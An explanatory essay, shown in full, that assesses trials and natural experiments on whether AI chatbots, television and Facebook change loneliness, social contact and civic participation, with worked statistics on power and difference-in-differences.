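The team released two versions of its results, and they differ on the main question of whether the assigned conditions affected participants differently. In the first version, for example, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. In its account of the trial, OpenAI also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. The revised version found no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, socialising with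 people, emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot.

The revised version is safer to rely on. Two of the three modes were compared with the third, and two of the three conversation types with the third, which makes four comparisons. Four outcomes bring the total to 16, and testing how each comparison varies with time spent doubles it to 32. One or two of those would look significant by chance. The claims about heavy users had another weakness, because nobody had assigned those people to be heavy users.

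The finding that remained after the revision has the same weakness. Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But they decided for themselves how long to chat, so the trial's randomisation doesn't show that heavier use caused those outcomes. OpenAI describes the links with extended daily use as "not causal". In effect, this part of the trial is a one-month panel study, and a breakup or another change in someone's life could explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

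To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign people different amounts, such as five minutes or an hour a day. They would then need to compare people by assigned time rather than actual use, because many people told to chat for an hour would stop after ten minutes.

Guingrich and Graziano's most striking result also concerns a factor they did not assign, which is how humanlike people found Replika. People who saw it as more humanlike said that it had done more good to their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which increases its effect on their dealings with other people. But seeing Replika as humanlike did not significantly predict scores on the social health scale, and a weaker version of the correlation appeared even among the word-game players after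 the first week. Perhaps people who enjoy an activity tend to speak well of it in every respect.

### Relief after a single conversation

The strongest evidence in favour of companion chatbots covers a much shorter period. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a conversation. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Hermann, a marketing scholar whom Schoenberger quotes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, calls this the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

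De Freitas and colleagues compared people's feelings just before and just after a chat, whereas students in the University of British Columbia trial reported how lonely they were after two weeks. This difference in timing might explain why a chatbot helped in the first study, while in the second a stranger helped and a chatbot didn't. The comfort of a chatbot may wear off within hours, while students who message each other every day gradually get to know each other. The two studies also used different chatbots and different people, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

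The psychologist Nicholas Epley offers a reason why the comfort might not last. In Fortune (2026), he argues that people who talk to a chatbot don't get the sense of being known by someone, because "in the end, there's nothing there". His claim goes further than the evidence, since people do report feeling understood by chatbots. But a month-long trial in Britain found that this feeling declined as the novelty wore off, which supports Epley.

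### Wanting the chatbot more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the largest trial of this kind. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the model encouraged a relationship by joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding in the user and expressing interest in them.

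The team controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model, $v$ is a direction that the team trained on pairs of friendly and detached replies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Each participant got one of five strengths between −1 (cold and formal) and +1 (very warm). The team steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold because users can override an instruction by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The model also stayed the same for the whole month, so no updates changed its behaviour during the trial.

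The vector changes more than warmth. Warmer versions of the model also flattered and agreed with users more, so some of the effects may come from flattery.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (those with positive $\lambda$) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But the warm versions also left people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern also seen in research on addiction.

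Both effects were strongest for moderately warm models ($\lambda = 0.5$) and weaker at full strength. The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, so the products people use are fairly close to the level with the strongest effects.

The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Their paid work was ending too, at £12 an hour, which might have saddened some of them. But participants were randomly assigned to versions of the model, and the pay was the same for every version, so it can't explain why people were sadder to leave the warm ones.

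The team also grouped participants by how their feelings had changed, and 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The paper treats this as a sign of dependency forming. The percentage is less alarming given that 68% of all participants wanted the chatbot more over time and 41% liked it less, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. Even this result is borderline, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test.

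Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health over the month. The gap between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness with contact and support from friends and family, it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. The feeling of being understood also fell, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster for the warm ones. These results fit the idea that chatbots give temporary relief but no lasting benefit.

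Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic of conversation. After a month, people who discussed their emotions and personal lives had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics, by 0.06 SD. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, the team compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. The emotional group was no different from them and the political group was 0.09 SD better off, which suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones did no harm. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the rest. It is also the closest the trial comes to comparing chatbot use with no chatbot use.

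### How many people a trial needs

"No significant effect" can mean that there was no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. A short calculation shows how large an effect a trial could have missed.

With $n$ people in each of two groups, the difference between their average scores varies by chance, with a typical error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of getting a significant result when there really is an effect. For this, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the typical error. The 2.8 is made up of 1.96, for the usual significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If $d$ is the size of the effect in SD, then

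$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}.$$

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Guingrich and Graziano assigned about 91 people to each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.42 SD. In total, 155 people finished, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 0.45 SD. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 67th. Few people would expect ten minutes a day with a chatbot to change loneliness that much in three weeks. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take 1,600 people per group.

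The same formula gives a rough idea of what the other trials could detect, assuming equal-sized groups and a simple comparison of final scores.

| Comparison | Length | People per group | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 3 weeks | 78 | 0.45 SD |
| Supportive chatbot or journal | 2 weeks | 99 | 0.40 SD |
| One chatbot mode or another | 4 weeks | 327 | 0.22 SD |
| Warm or cold model | 4 weeks | 800 | 0.14 SD |

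Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of $r$, the number of people needed is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 576 people per group instead of 1,600. Zhao and colleagues, who took AI away from people instead of assigning it, could detect a fall in loneliness of about 0.10 SD with only 625 participants, partly because they measured each person more than once.

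### What a null result over three weeks can exclude

If the Replika and word-game groups had finished with exactly the same average loneliness, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −0.3 to 0.3 SD. The trial is therefore good evidence that using Replika for ten minutes a day over three weeks does not greatly change the average adult's social life, for better or worse. But the interval would still include effects up to three times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, in either direction.

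Kirk and colleagues' intervals are much narrower, and make it unlikely that a month with a warm model harms social health by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation compared with a month with a cold one. The result provides little evidence on whether both are worse than no AI. It is also an average across the general population, so a serious effect on a few vulnerable people would barely change it.

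Slow effects are the hardest to exclude. When harm accumulates, running a trial for longer helps far more than recruiting more people. For example, if a chatbot made people lonelier by 0.03 SD every month, a one-month trial would need almost 18,000 people per group to detect the effect. After a year the effect would have reached 0.36 SD, and about 125 people per group would be enough.

Keeping the groups apart for that long is difficult, as Kraut's team found when it gave free internet access to only half of its computer buyers. Chatbots are easier to get now than internet access was then, and a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial.

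## Trials that take the technology away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a technology and pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a time. The accountant would be an ideal participant, because she has had a chatbot for years and giving her one would change nothing. A trial could give one to a colleague who has never used AI, but a month is too short for him to rearrange his working life around it as she has. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people who don't use AI are becoming scarce, so trials that introduce it will get harder to run.

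This design estimates how the accountant's next few weeks would differ if she stopped using AI instead of continuing. This is a narrower question than how AI has changed her life.

### Payment, blocking and a control group that also stops

Few people will give up a useful tool for nothing, so researchers pay them. Zhao and colleagues offered ChatGPT users $40 a week to go two weeks without it. They asked people whether they would accept before assigning them to groups, so that both groups would include only those willing to stop for that amount. The results therefore apply only to such people, and users who would refuse may be the ones whose lives AI has changed most. Of the 7,900 people screened, 1,250 met all the conditions, which included using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

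Researchers then have to make sure that people really stop. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The extension also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations on other devices. If someone used a different assistant on their phone, the team would know only if that person admitted it, and participants who admitted it could lose their bonus.

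The control group also stops using AI, but only briefly, for one day in this trial. If it carried on as usual, only the other group would feel that it was taking part in a study about giving up AI, which could affect its answers. People might also be more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Because both groups stop for a day, the comparison covers only the remaining 13 days. The groups still differed in pay, since people who stayed off AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and the control group earned $5.71.

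### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD, and their political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD. After the trial, they still used Facebook much less than the control group.

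A far larger trial took place before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users whose accounts Meta switched off. In each sample, 27% received $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest received $25 for staying off for the first week only. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

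Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 SD, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. The Instagram effect was larger among women under 25, at 0.11 SD, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

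Later trials reproduced the political results of 2018 less consistently. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the effects on polarisation were close to zero, and leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, repeated the experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election. Those who left Facebook felt slightly better and knew less about the news, but were no less polarised overall. An earlier trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that leaving Facebook made people more polarised towards other ethnic groups. The effect of removing a technology can therefore depend on the country and the moment, so one trial of AI in one country won't be enough to establish its effects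 in general.

Studies disagree even about the effect on well-being. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled trials of breaks lasting from one day to nearly a month. According to PsyPost, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and longer breaks worked no better than short ones. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed an earlier review of 27 trials, which they criticised for ignoring how long people abstained, and concluded in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that the interventions do help. If the true effect is about 0.05 standard deviations, such disagreement is to be expected, because most of the individual trials were much too small to detect it.

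The 2020 trial also measured what people did with the time they saved, which matters for AI. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. They spent the rest of that time on other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, rather than with time away from the phone.

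Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following the same people over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, in unpredictable directions and sometimes with the wrong sign. This is a good reason to give trials more weight than the panel studies of chatbots, even though the panels lasted much longer.

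### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues ran their trial between May and July 2026, with 306 ChatGPT users in the two-week group and 319 in the control group. The table shows the differences between the groups, adjusted for baseline differences.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with control | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
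| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
| Number of people interacted with each day | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD | Yes |

The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the things that increased, although the average difference between the groups was not significant. The gap did grow significantly from day to day. People felt less lonely, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

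About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. They were much more like the accountant than the widower, so the trial can't show how losing Replika would affect him.

Having to ask other people for help again may be only a small part of why giving up a work tool made people less lonely. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. More answers (18.8%) mentioned seeking out more interaction in general, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described little or no change. However, people may have turned to colleagues and friends in place of AI without noticing, and these answers would not show that.

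The team also tested whether people's social lives one week into the trial explained their loneliness at the end. In separate analyses, more time spent socialising accounted for a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness, and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for a 0.054 SD fall. These results are exploratory, and randomisation doesn't rule out other explanations for them, because the researchers did not assign anyone to socialise.

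The effect on loneliness varied with the age of people's accounts (an interaction of −0.11) but not with their daily minutes of use (0.00). If AI displaces human contact, the effect should be strongest among heavy users, who lose the most when it is taken away. Minutes may be the wrong measure, though. The accountant spends one minute asking ChatGPT a question she would once have walked down the corridor to ask, while an hour spent polishing a report with it may not replace any conversation. People are also bad at estimating how long they use an app, which would hide a real link. The 2020 social media trial also found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users.

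### How solid the result is

The fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD is only just statistically significant (p = 0.028), with an implied 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, and given the trial's noise, only estimates above roughly 0.09 SD could reach significance. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about the size of Facebook's effect on mood, the result could be significant only if the trial overestimated it. Early social media trials may have overestimated effects in this way. The seven trials before the much larger 2020 trial had an average effect of 0.11 SD, about twice what the 2020 trial found, and the highest estimate (0.47 SD) came from a trial with 140 people.

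Almost all the outcomes are self-reports from people who knew which group they were in. Someone who agrees to spend two weeks without AI may expect to see more of other people, and may then notice and report conversations she would otherwise have forgotten. A general wish to please the researchers, or pleasure at earning an extra $74, should also have improved reported mood, which did not improve. But a specific expectation that life without AI is more sociable would produce this pattern of results.

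Dropout is a more serious problem than in the social media trials. By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the treated group were still answering surveys, compared with 74% of the control group. The gap in the 2020 trial was about two percentage points. In the worst case, the additional people who stayed in the treated group would be its least lonely members. Making the groups comparable would then mean removing the least lonely 13.5% of the treated group, which would raise its average loneliness by about 0.25 SD. Adjusting for loneliness at the start might reduce this increase to about 0.15 SD, which could still eliminate the effect.

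The worst case is unlikely, because Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to the participants who most resembled the people who had left. But reweighting can't correct for differences that the first survey didn't record. The reweighted analysis was closer than their main one to the analysis they had registered in advance, which compared only the start and the end of the trial. The main analysis also used all the surveys in between.

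The follow-up two weeks later is harder to interpret. It covered 233 of the 306 people in the treated group (76%) and 209 of the 319 in the control group (66%). If AI causes loneliness by replacing human contact, the gap in loneliness should have closed as people went back to using AI, but it didn't. The treated group did report spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time.

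This result has several possible explanations. The records may have missed a real drop in use, because they covered only ChatGPT and came from only half of the original participants. The two-week break may have revived a few friendships, which then continued. Participants who believed the break had changed them may also have answered accordingly. The apparent growth of the effect from 0.10 to 0.16 SD is small enough that it could easily be chance.

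On balance, the trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI assistants reduces contact with other people. It needs repeating with several thousand participants, preferably with a measure of contact that doesn't rely on their memory.

### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Suppose that the result is right and that two weeks without AI reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. It would be tempting to conclude that years of AI use had raised it by the same amount. That doesn't follow. Let $Y_{\text{using}}$ be the loneliness of a long-standing user who carries on, $Y_{\text{stopped}}$ her loneliness if she stops for two weeks, and $Y_{\text{never}}$ what it would be now if she had never used AI. Then

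$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{using}} - Y_{\text{never}}}_{\text{effect of years of use}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{using}} - Y_{\text{stopped}})}_{\text{measured by the trial}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{stopped}} - Y_{\text{never}})}_{\text{left after two weeks off}}.$$

The two effects are equal only if the last term is zero, which would mean that two weeks off puts her exactly where she would have been without AI.

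Suppose the accountant scores 2.40 on the four-point loneliness scale while she uses ChatGPT and 2.35 after two weeks without it. If she would have scored 2.10 had she never used it, ChatGPT has made her 0.30 points lonelier, and the trial detects only a sixth of that increase. This could happen if the colleague she used to consult now has lunch with other people, and two weeks is too short to rebuild that relationship.

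But she might also have scored 2.45 if she had never used AI, because AI let her leave the office on time and spend those evenings with friends. In that case, years of AI use have made her slightly less lonely. Stopping also makes her less lonely, because she keeps the friends she made and the break prompts her to call a few more. A removal trial would then wrongly suggest that AI had been bad for her social life.

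People can also cope with a short break in ways that wouldn't work for long. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without AI for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again. One stopped polishing the English in emails to a professor. People can't postpone work for five years, so these responses are weak evidence of what life without AI would be like.

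The same diaries suggest that years of use can change how people feel about asking for help. Participants expected others to find their questions tiresome, and one feared being seen as a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks what they could easily look up. Some asked people anyway, and two found this more helpful than asking AI. One participant guessed that if the study had lasted a year, people would have discussed things together more. Oh and colleagues studied only ten people and had no control group, so they can't show how common any of this is. But their findings make it plausible that the first days without AI are unusually awkward and that the social benefits take longer to arrive, which would fit the widening gap that Zhao and colleagues found.

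A trial like this also leaves everyone else's use of AI unchanged. Allcott and colleagues make the same point about Instagram, noting that its spread through the whole population over 15 years could have had quite different effects from keeping a few individuals off it for five extra weeks.

A longer trial would help to separate the novelty of a break from its lasting effects, but paying 306 people $40 a week to give up AI for a year would cost about $640,000. Many people whose jobs depend on AI could not take part for any realistic payment. Everyone in the study would also have used AI before the trial, so researchers would still have to estimate $Y_{\text{never}}$ from people who never had the technology or got it later.

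## Comparing places that got television or Facebook at different times

Television reached some towns years before others, often because of a mountain, a licensing rule or a shortage of transmitters. Researchers can use data from the late towns before television arrived to estimate how the early towns would have fared without it, which is the $Y_{\text{never}}$ that a removal trial can't supply. Comparing early and late towns is the main way to measure effects that take years to develop, because nobody has to be paid to stay in a group. The comparison also captures spillovers, since the technology reaches a person's friends and neighbours too.

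### Two towns and four numbers

Suppose an early town gets television in 1950 and a late town gets it in 1954. These invented figures show how many club meetings the average adult attends each month.

| | 1949 | 1952 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town | 4.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Late town | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate, the method of the Reddit study of Replika users, is the early town's change minus the late town's:

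$$\text{effect} = (3.1 - 4.0) - (3.2 - 3.5) = -0.9 + 0.3 = -0.6$$

Looking only at the early town would overstate television's effect by attributing the whole fall of 0.9 to it, although attendance was also falling where there was no television. Comparing the two towns only in 1952 would show a gap of just 0.1 and understate the effect, because the early town had been more sociable to begin with.

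The estimate is right only if attendance in the early town would also have fallen by 0.3 without television. This is the parallel-trends assumption. In the earlier notation, where $Y(0)$ is the outcome without the technology, it is

$$\text{average change in } Y(0)_{\text{early}} = \text{average change in } Y(0)_{\text{late}}.$$

The towns may start at different levels, as these two do, but they must be heading in the same direction at the same speed.

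Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because they can't observe the early town in 1952 without television. They usually check whether attendance in the two towns followed similar trends before television arrived. If attendance in the early town had already dropped from 4.6 to 4.0 between 1946 and 1949, while the late town stayed at 3.5, the early town was losing 0.6 meetings relative to the late one before it had any television. The whole estimate could then reflect a decline that was already under way. Matching trends before 1950 would make the assumption more believable, but they couldn't rule out another cause that came later, such as a factory closure in the early town in 1951. Researchers therefore also ask why some places got the technology first, and whether those reasons could have affected the outcome in some other way.

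Comparing many towns creates another problem, which is worst for effects that build up. Suppose each year of television reduces attendance by 0.2 meetings, and nothing else changes. A late town gets television in 1954, and a researcher compares its change in attendance from 1953 to 1955 with that of an early town. The late town has lost 0.2 meetings. The early town has lost another 0.4 over the same two years, because the effect there is still growing. The estimate is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, so television appears to make people more sociable. Older studies often pooled such comparisons with valid ones. Newer methods compare each town only with places that don't have the technology yet.

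### A Canadian town and 600 Indonesian villages

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the best-known claim about television and social life in his lecture *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), where he named television as the main suspect in the decline of Americans' social capital. Social capital means the groups, networks and trust that connect people. Putnam's evidence was mostly correlational. Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that when Putnam expanded the argument into the book *Bowling Alone*, he relied on a single study to show causation.

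The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams led that study and published its results as a book in 1986. Her team visited three small towns in British Columbia in 1973 and again two years later. One town, which they called Notel, got its first television channel just after the first visit. Unitel had one channel throughout, and Multitel had four. Adults in Notel took part in fewer community activities after television arrived. For *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (1978), Joy, a member of the team, had observers record physical and verbal aggression among 120 children in school playgrounds on each visit. Aggression rose significantly in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns.

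Only one town gained television during the study, so another change in Notel, such as a new head teacher, could have produced the same pattern. Observing 1,200 children instead of 120 would have made each town's average more precise but would not have ruled this out. The comparison towns already had television, so they show how children behave once they are used to it, not how Notel's children would have behaved without it. Two years was also too short to tell whether the change would last. Joy thought the most likely cause was that television was new and exciting to these children, which suggests the effect would fade. But she also expected some of the aggression to persist, because children learn from television that aggression works.

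Olken studied over 600 villages in the Indonesian provinces of East and Central Java, where mountains block the television signal to some villages but not to others nearby. He compared villages within the same district in 2003 and 2004. For each additional television channel a village could receive, people spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and about seven more listening to the radio. Radio listening also rose because places with good television reception usually have good radio reception.

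For each additional channel, hamlet heads reported about 7% fewer social groups in the village and 11% lower attendance at group meetings, and the villagers Olken surveyed reported taking part in about 4% fewer types of groups. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs shrank most, while religious groups showed no significant change. Informal visits did not replace the meetings and, if anything, also fell. The share of people who said people in general can be trusted dropped by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 25%. Trust in people from the same neighbourhood hardly changed.

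Attendance at meetings fell little compared with the rise in media time. Fourteen minutes a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months. The average adult attended about 11 meetings in that time, so an 11% fall is roughly one meeting. Most of the extra viewing and listening must have replaced other activities or, in the case of radio, happened alongside them. If each extra hour of media had displaced an hour with other people, the effect would have been far larger.

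This part of the study compares villages at one point in time, so it depends on villages with better reception being otherwise like the rest. Olken checked 24 characteristics and found that three were related to the number of channels. One was whether the village had a social welfare group in 1990, before private television existed, which is a concern because it resembles the outcome. None of the three remained significant after he dropped the subdistricts with the best and worst reception for their district.

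He then ran a before-and-after comparison for all of rural Indonesia. Until 1993, only a state channel was available outside the capital. Over the following decade, private stations reached some areas but not others. Each additional channel reduced the chance that someone took part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. This comparison rules out fixed differences between places as an explanation, which makes the first result much more convincing. Both results, though, compare more television with less, rather than with none. In the Java survey, 70% of households owned a set and 97% watched at least a little on an average day.

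Putnam had also argued that places with less social capital are worse governed. Olken could test this because every village in his Java survey was building a road with public money. With each additional television channel, attendance at meetings about the road fell by 3%. But just as many people spoke at the meetings, and they were no less likely to raise corruption. The gap between the village's reported spending on the road and engineers' estimates of its cost was, if anything, smaller. Perhaps the people who stayed at home would not have spoken anyway.

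### Children who grew up with television

Researchers could study the effects of growing up with television by comparing children of different ages in places that got it in different years.

American cities got television between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. The government stopped licensing new stations from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between stations, which delayed television in many cities for reasons unrelated to their children. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) used the test results of more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. In a city that got television in 1954, the twelfth-graders had started school before it arrived, while the sixth-graders had had it since infancy. In a city with television since 1948, both groups had grown up with it. If early television harms learning, sixth-graders should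 score lower relative to twelfth-graders in the first city than in the second.

Children who had television for more of their preschool years did not score lower on later tests. The estimated effect of each additional year was a gain of about 0.02 SD, which was not significantly different from zero, and the data ruled out harm of more than about 0.03 SD a year. Over five preschool years, the largest plausible harm would be about 0.15 SD. Cities that got television early were larger and richer, so the researchers adjusted for population and income. After that adjustment, they found that differences in exposure were unrelated to family background and other things that affect test scores.

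Television helped children most when it replaced activities that taught them little. On tests of vocabulary, reading and general knowledge, the effects were more positive for children whose families did not speak English at home and for those whose mothers had not finished high school. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the effect may have been smaller or even negative for children with educated parents and plenty of books. The near-zero average effect may therefore combine gains for some children with losses for others.

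But all the students had television by 1965, so the study can detect only the lasting effect of having had it early. If television lowered everyone's scores in adolescence, they would fall equally in every city and the comparison would not show the effect.

Italian television had a less benign effect. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached about half the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990. At first it broadcast almost nothing but films and light entertainment, while the state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half its airtime to news and educational programmes. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places with a strong and a weak Mediaset signal in 1985. They adjusted for how strong the signal would have been if the land were flat, so the remaining differences came mostly from where hills happened to block it.

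Places with a signal one standard deviation stronger gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994, and the difference lasted until 2008. By then, every town had had Mediaset for about two decades, and the early towns had received it only about three years sooner on average. In 2013, places with a stronger signal instead gave more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with no connection to Berlusconi, so gratitude to him for the entertainment on his channels is an unlikely explanation.

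The effect on voting came from people who were under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the age groups that watched most. The older group later watched Mediaset's news, which favoured Berlusconi. Among those who had been children, people with a stronger signal scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy in 2012. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association.

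These effects are surprisingly large for a few years' head start, and the size of the effect on skills is doubtful. The numeracy and literacy tests covered only 4,598 Italians of all ages, and the literacy result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Durante and colleagues also had test scores for about 1.36 million young men called up for military service, who were aged 7 to 12 in 1985. A stronger signal lowered their scores by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale of general intelligence. That supports the direction of the effect but suggests that it was small for most people. The effect was more noticeable among the lowest scorers. The share who scored too low to serve rose by at least 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%.

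The American and Italian results are hard to reconcile if television has the same effect whatever it shows. Spread over three years, the Italian numeracy estimate comes to about 0.08 SD a year, nearly three times the largest harm that the American study could not rule out. Content is the most likely explanation, since Mediaset offered cartoons and variety shows to children who could otherwise have watched RAI's educational programmes, read or played. The economist Mathias Bühler also found that the effect depended on the broadcaster in Canada, but there the arrival of television reduced voter turnout only in districts served by public television. So whether television helps or harms civic life does not depend only on how serious its programmes are.

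### How well Putnam's claim has held up

Putnam was probably right that television can reduce participation and trust. The best evidence comes from Indonesia, from a study design much stronger than anything he had in 1995. But Indonesian villages had unusually many groups, about one for every 15 adults, so there was more participation to lose.

Olken's data don't settle whether television explains the decline in America. They imply that each additional minute a day of television and radio reduces the number of groups by 0.44%. American homes with television already had it on for more than four and a half hours a day in 1950. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 119%, which is impossible, so the effect of the first few minutes can't be scaled up to hours. Forecasting the effects of all-day AI use across a society from a small trial would have the same problem.

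Putnam blamed much of the decline on generational change, with people who grew up watching television joining fewer groups than their parents had. The Italian study supports this explanation better than the idea that adults stayed in to watch television. People who were between 10 and 54 when they could first watch Mediaset showed no significant fall in political interest or membership of associations. If AI works in the same way, studies of adults could keep finding small effects for years while larger ones develop in children now at primary school.

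### Facebook, one college at a time

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and was then extended to other American colleges in stages, until anyone could join in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that did not have it yet. It used the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and 17 rounds of a national survey of student health.

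Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits already put them at higher risk of poor mental health.

Colleges that got Facebook early might have been changing differently anyway, for example because their students were under growing academic pressure. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, which accounts for gradual differences but not sudden ones. They also used newer methods that avoid comparing late colleges with ones where the effect may still be growing. Finally, they compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different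 lengths of time. This comparison doesn't depend on different colleges having parallel trends, and it found an effect in the same direction. Over the two and a half years they could observe, the harm, if anything, grew with exposure.

The effect seems to have come from students comparing themselves with others. It was stronger among those likely to feel left out, such as students who lived off campus. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank after Facebook arrived. The researchers found no significant evidence that the harm came from students spending disruptive amounts of time online, so someone who measured only hours of use would have missed the role of comparison.

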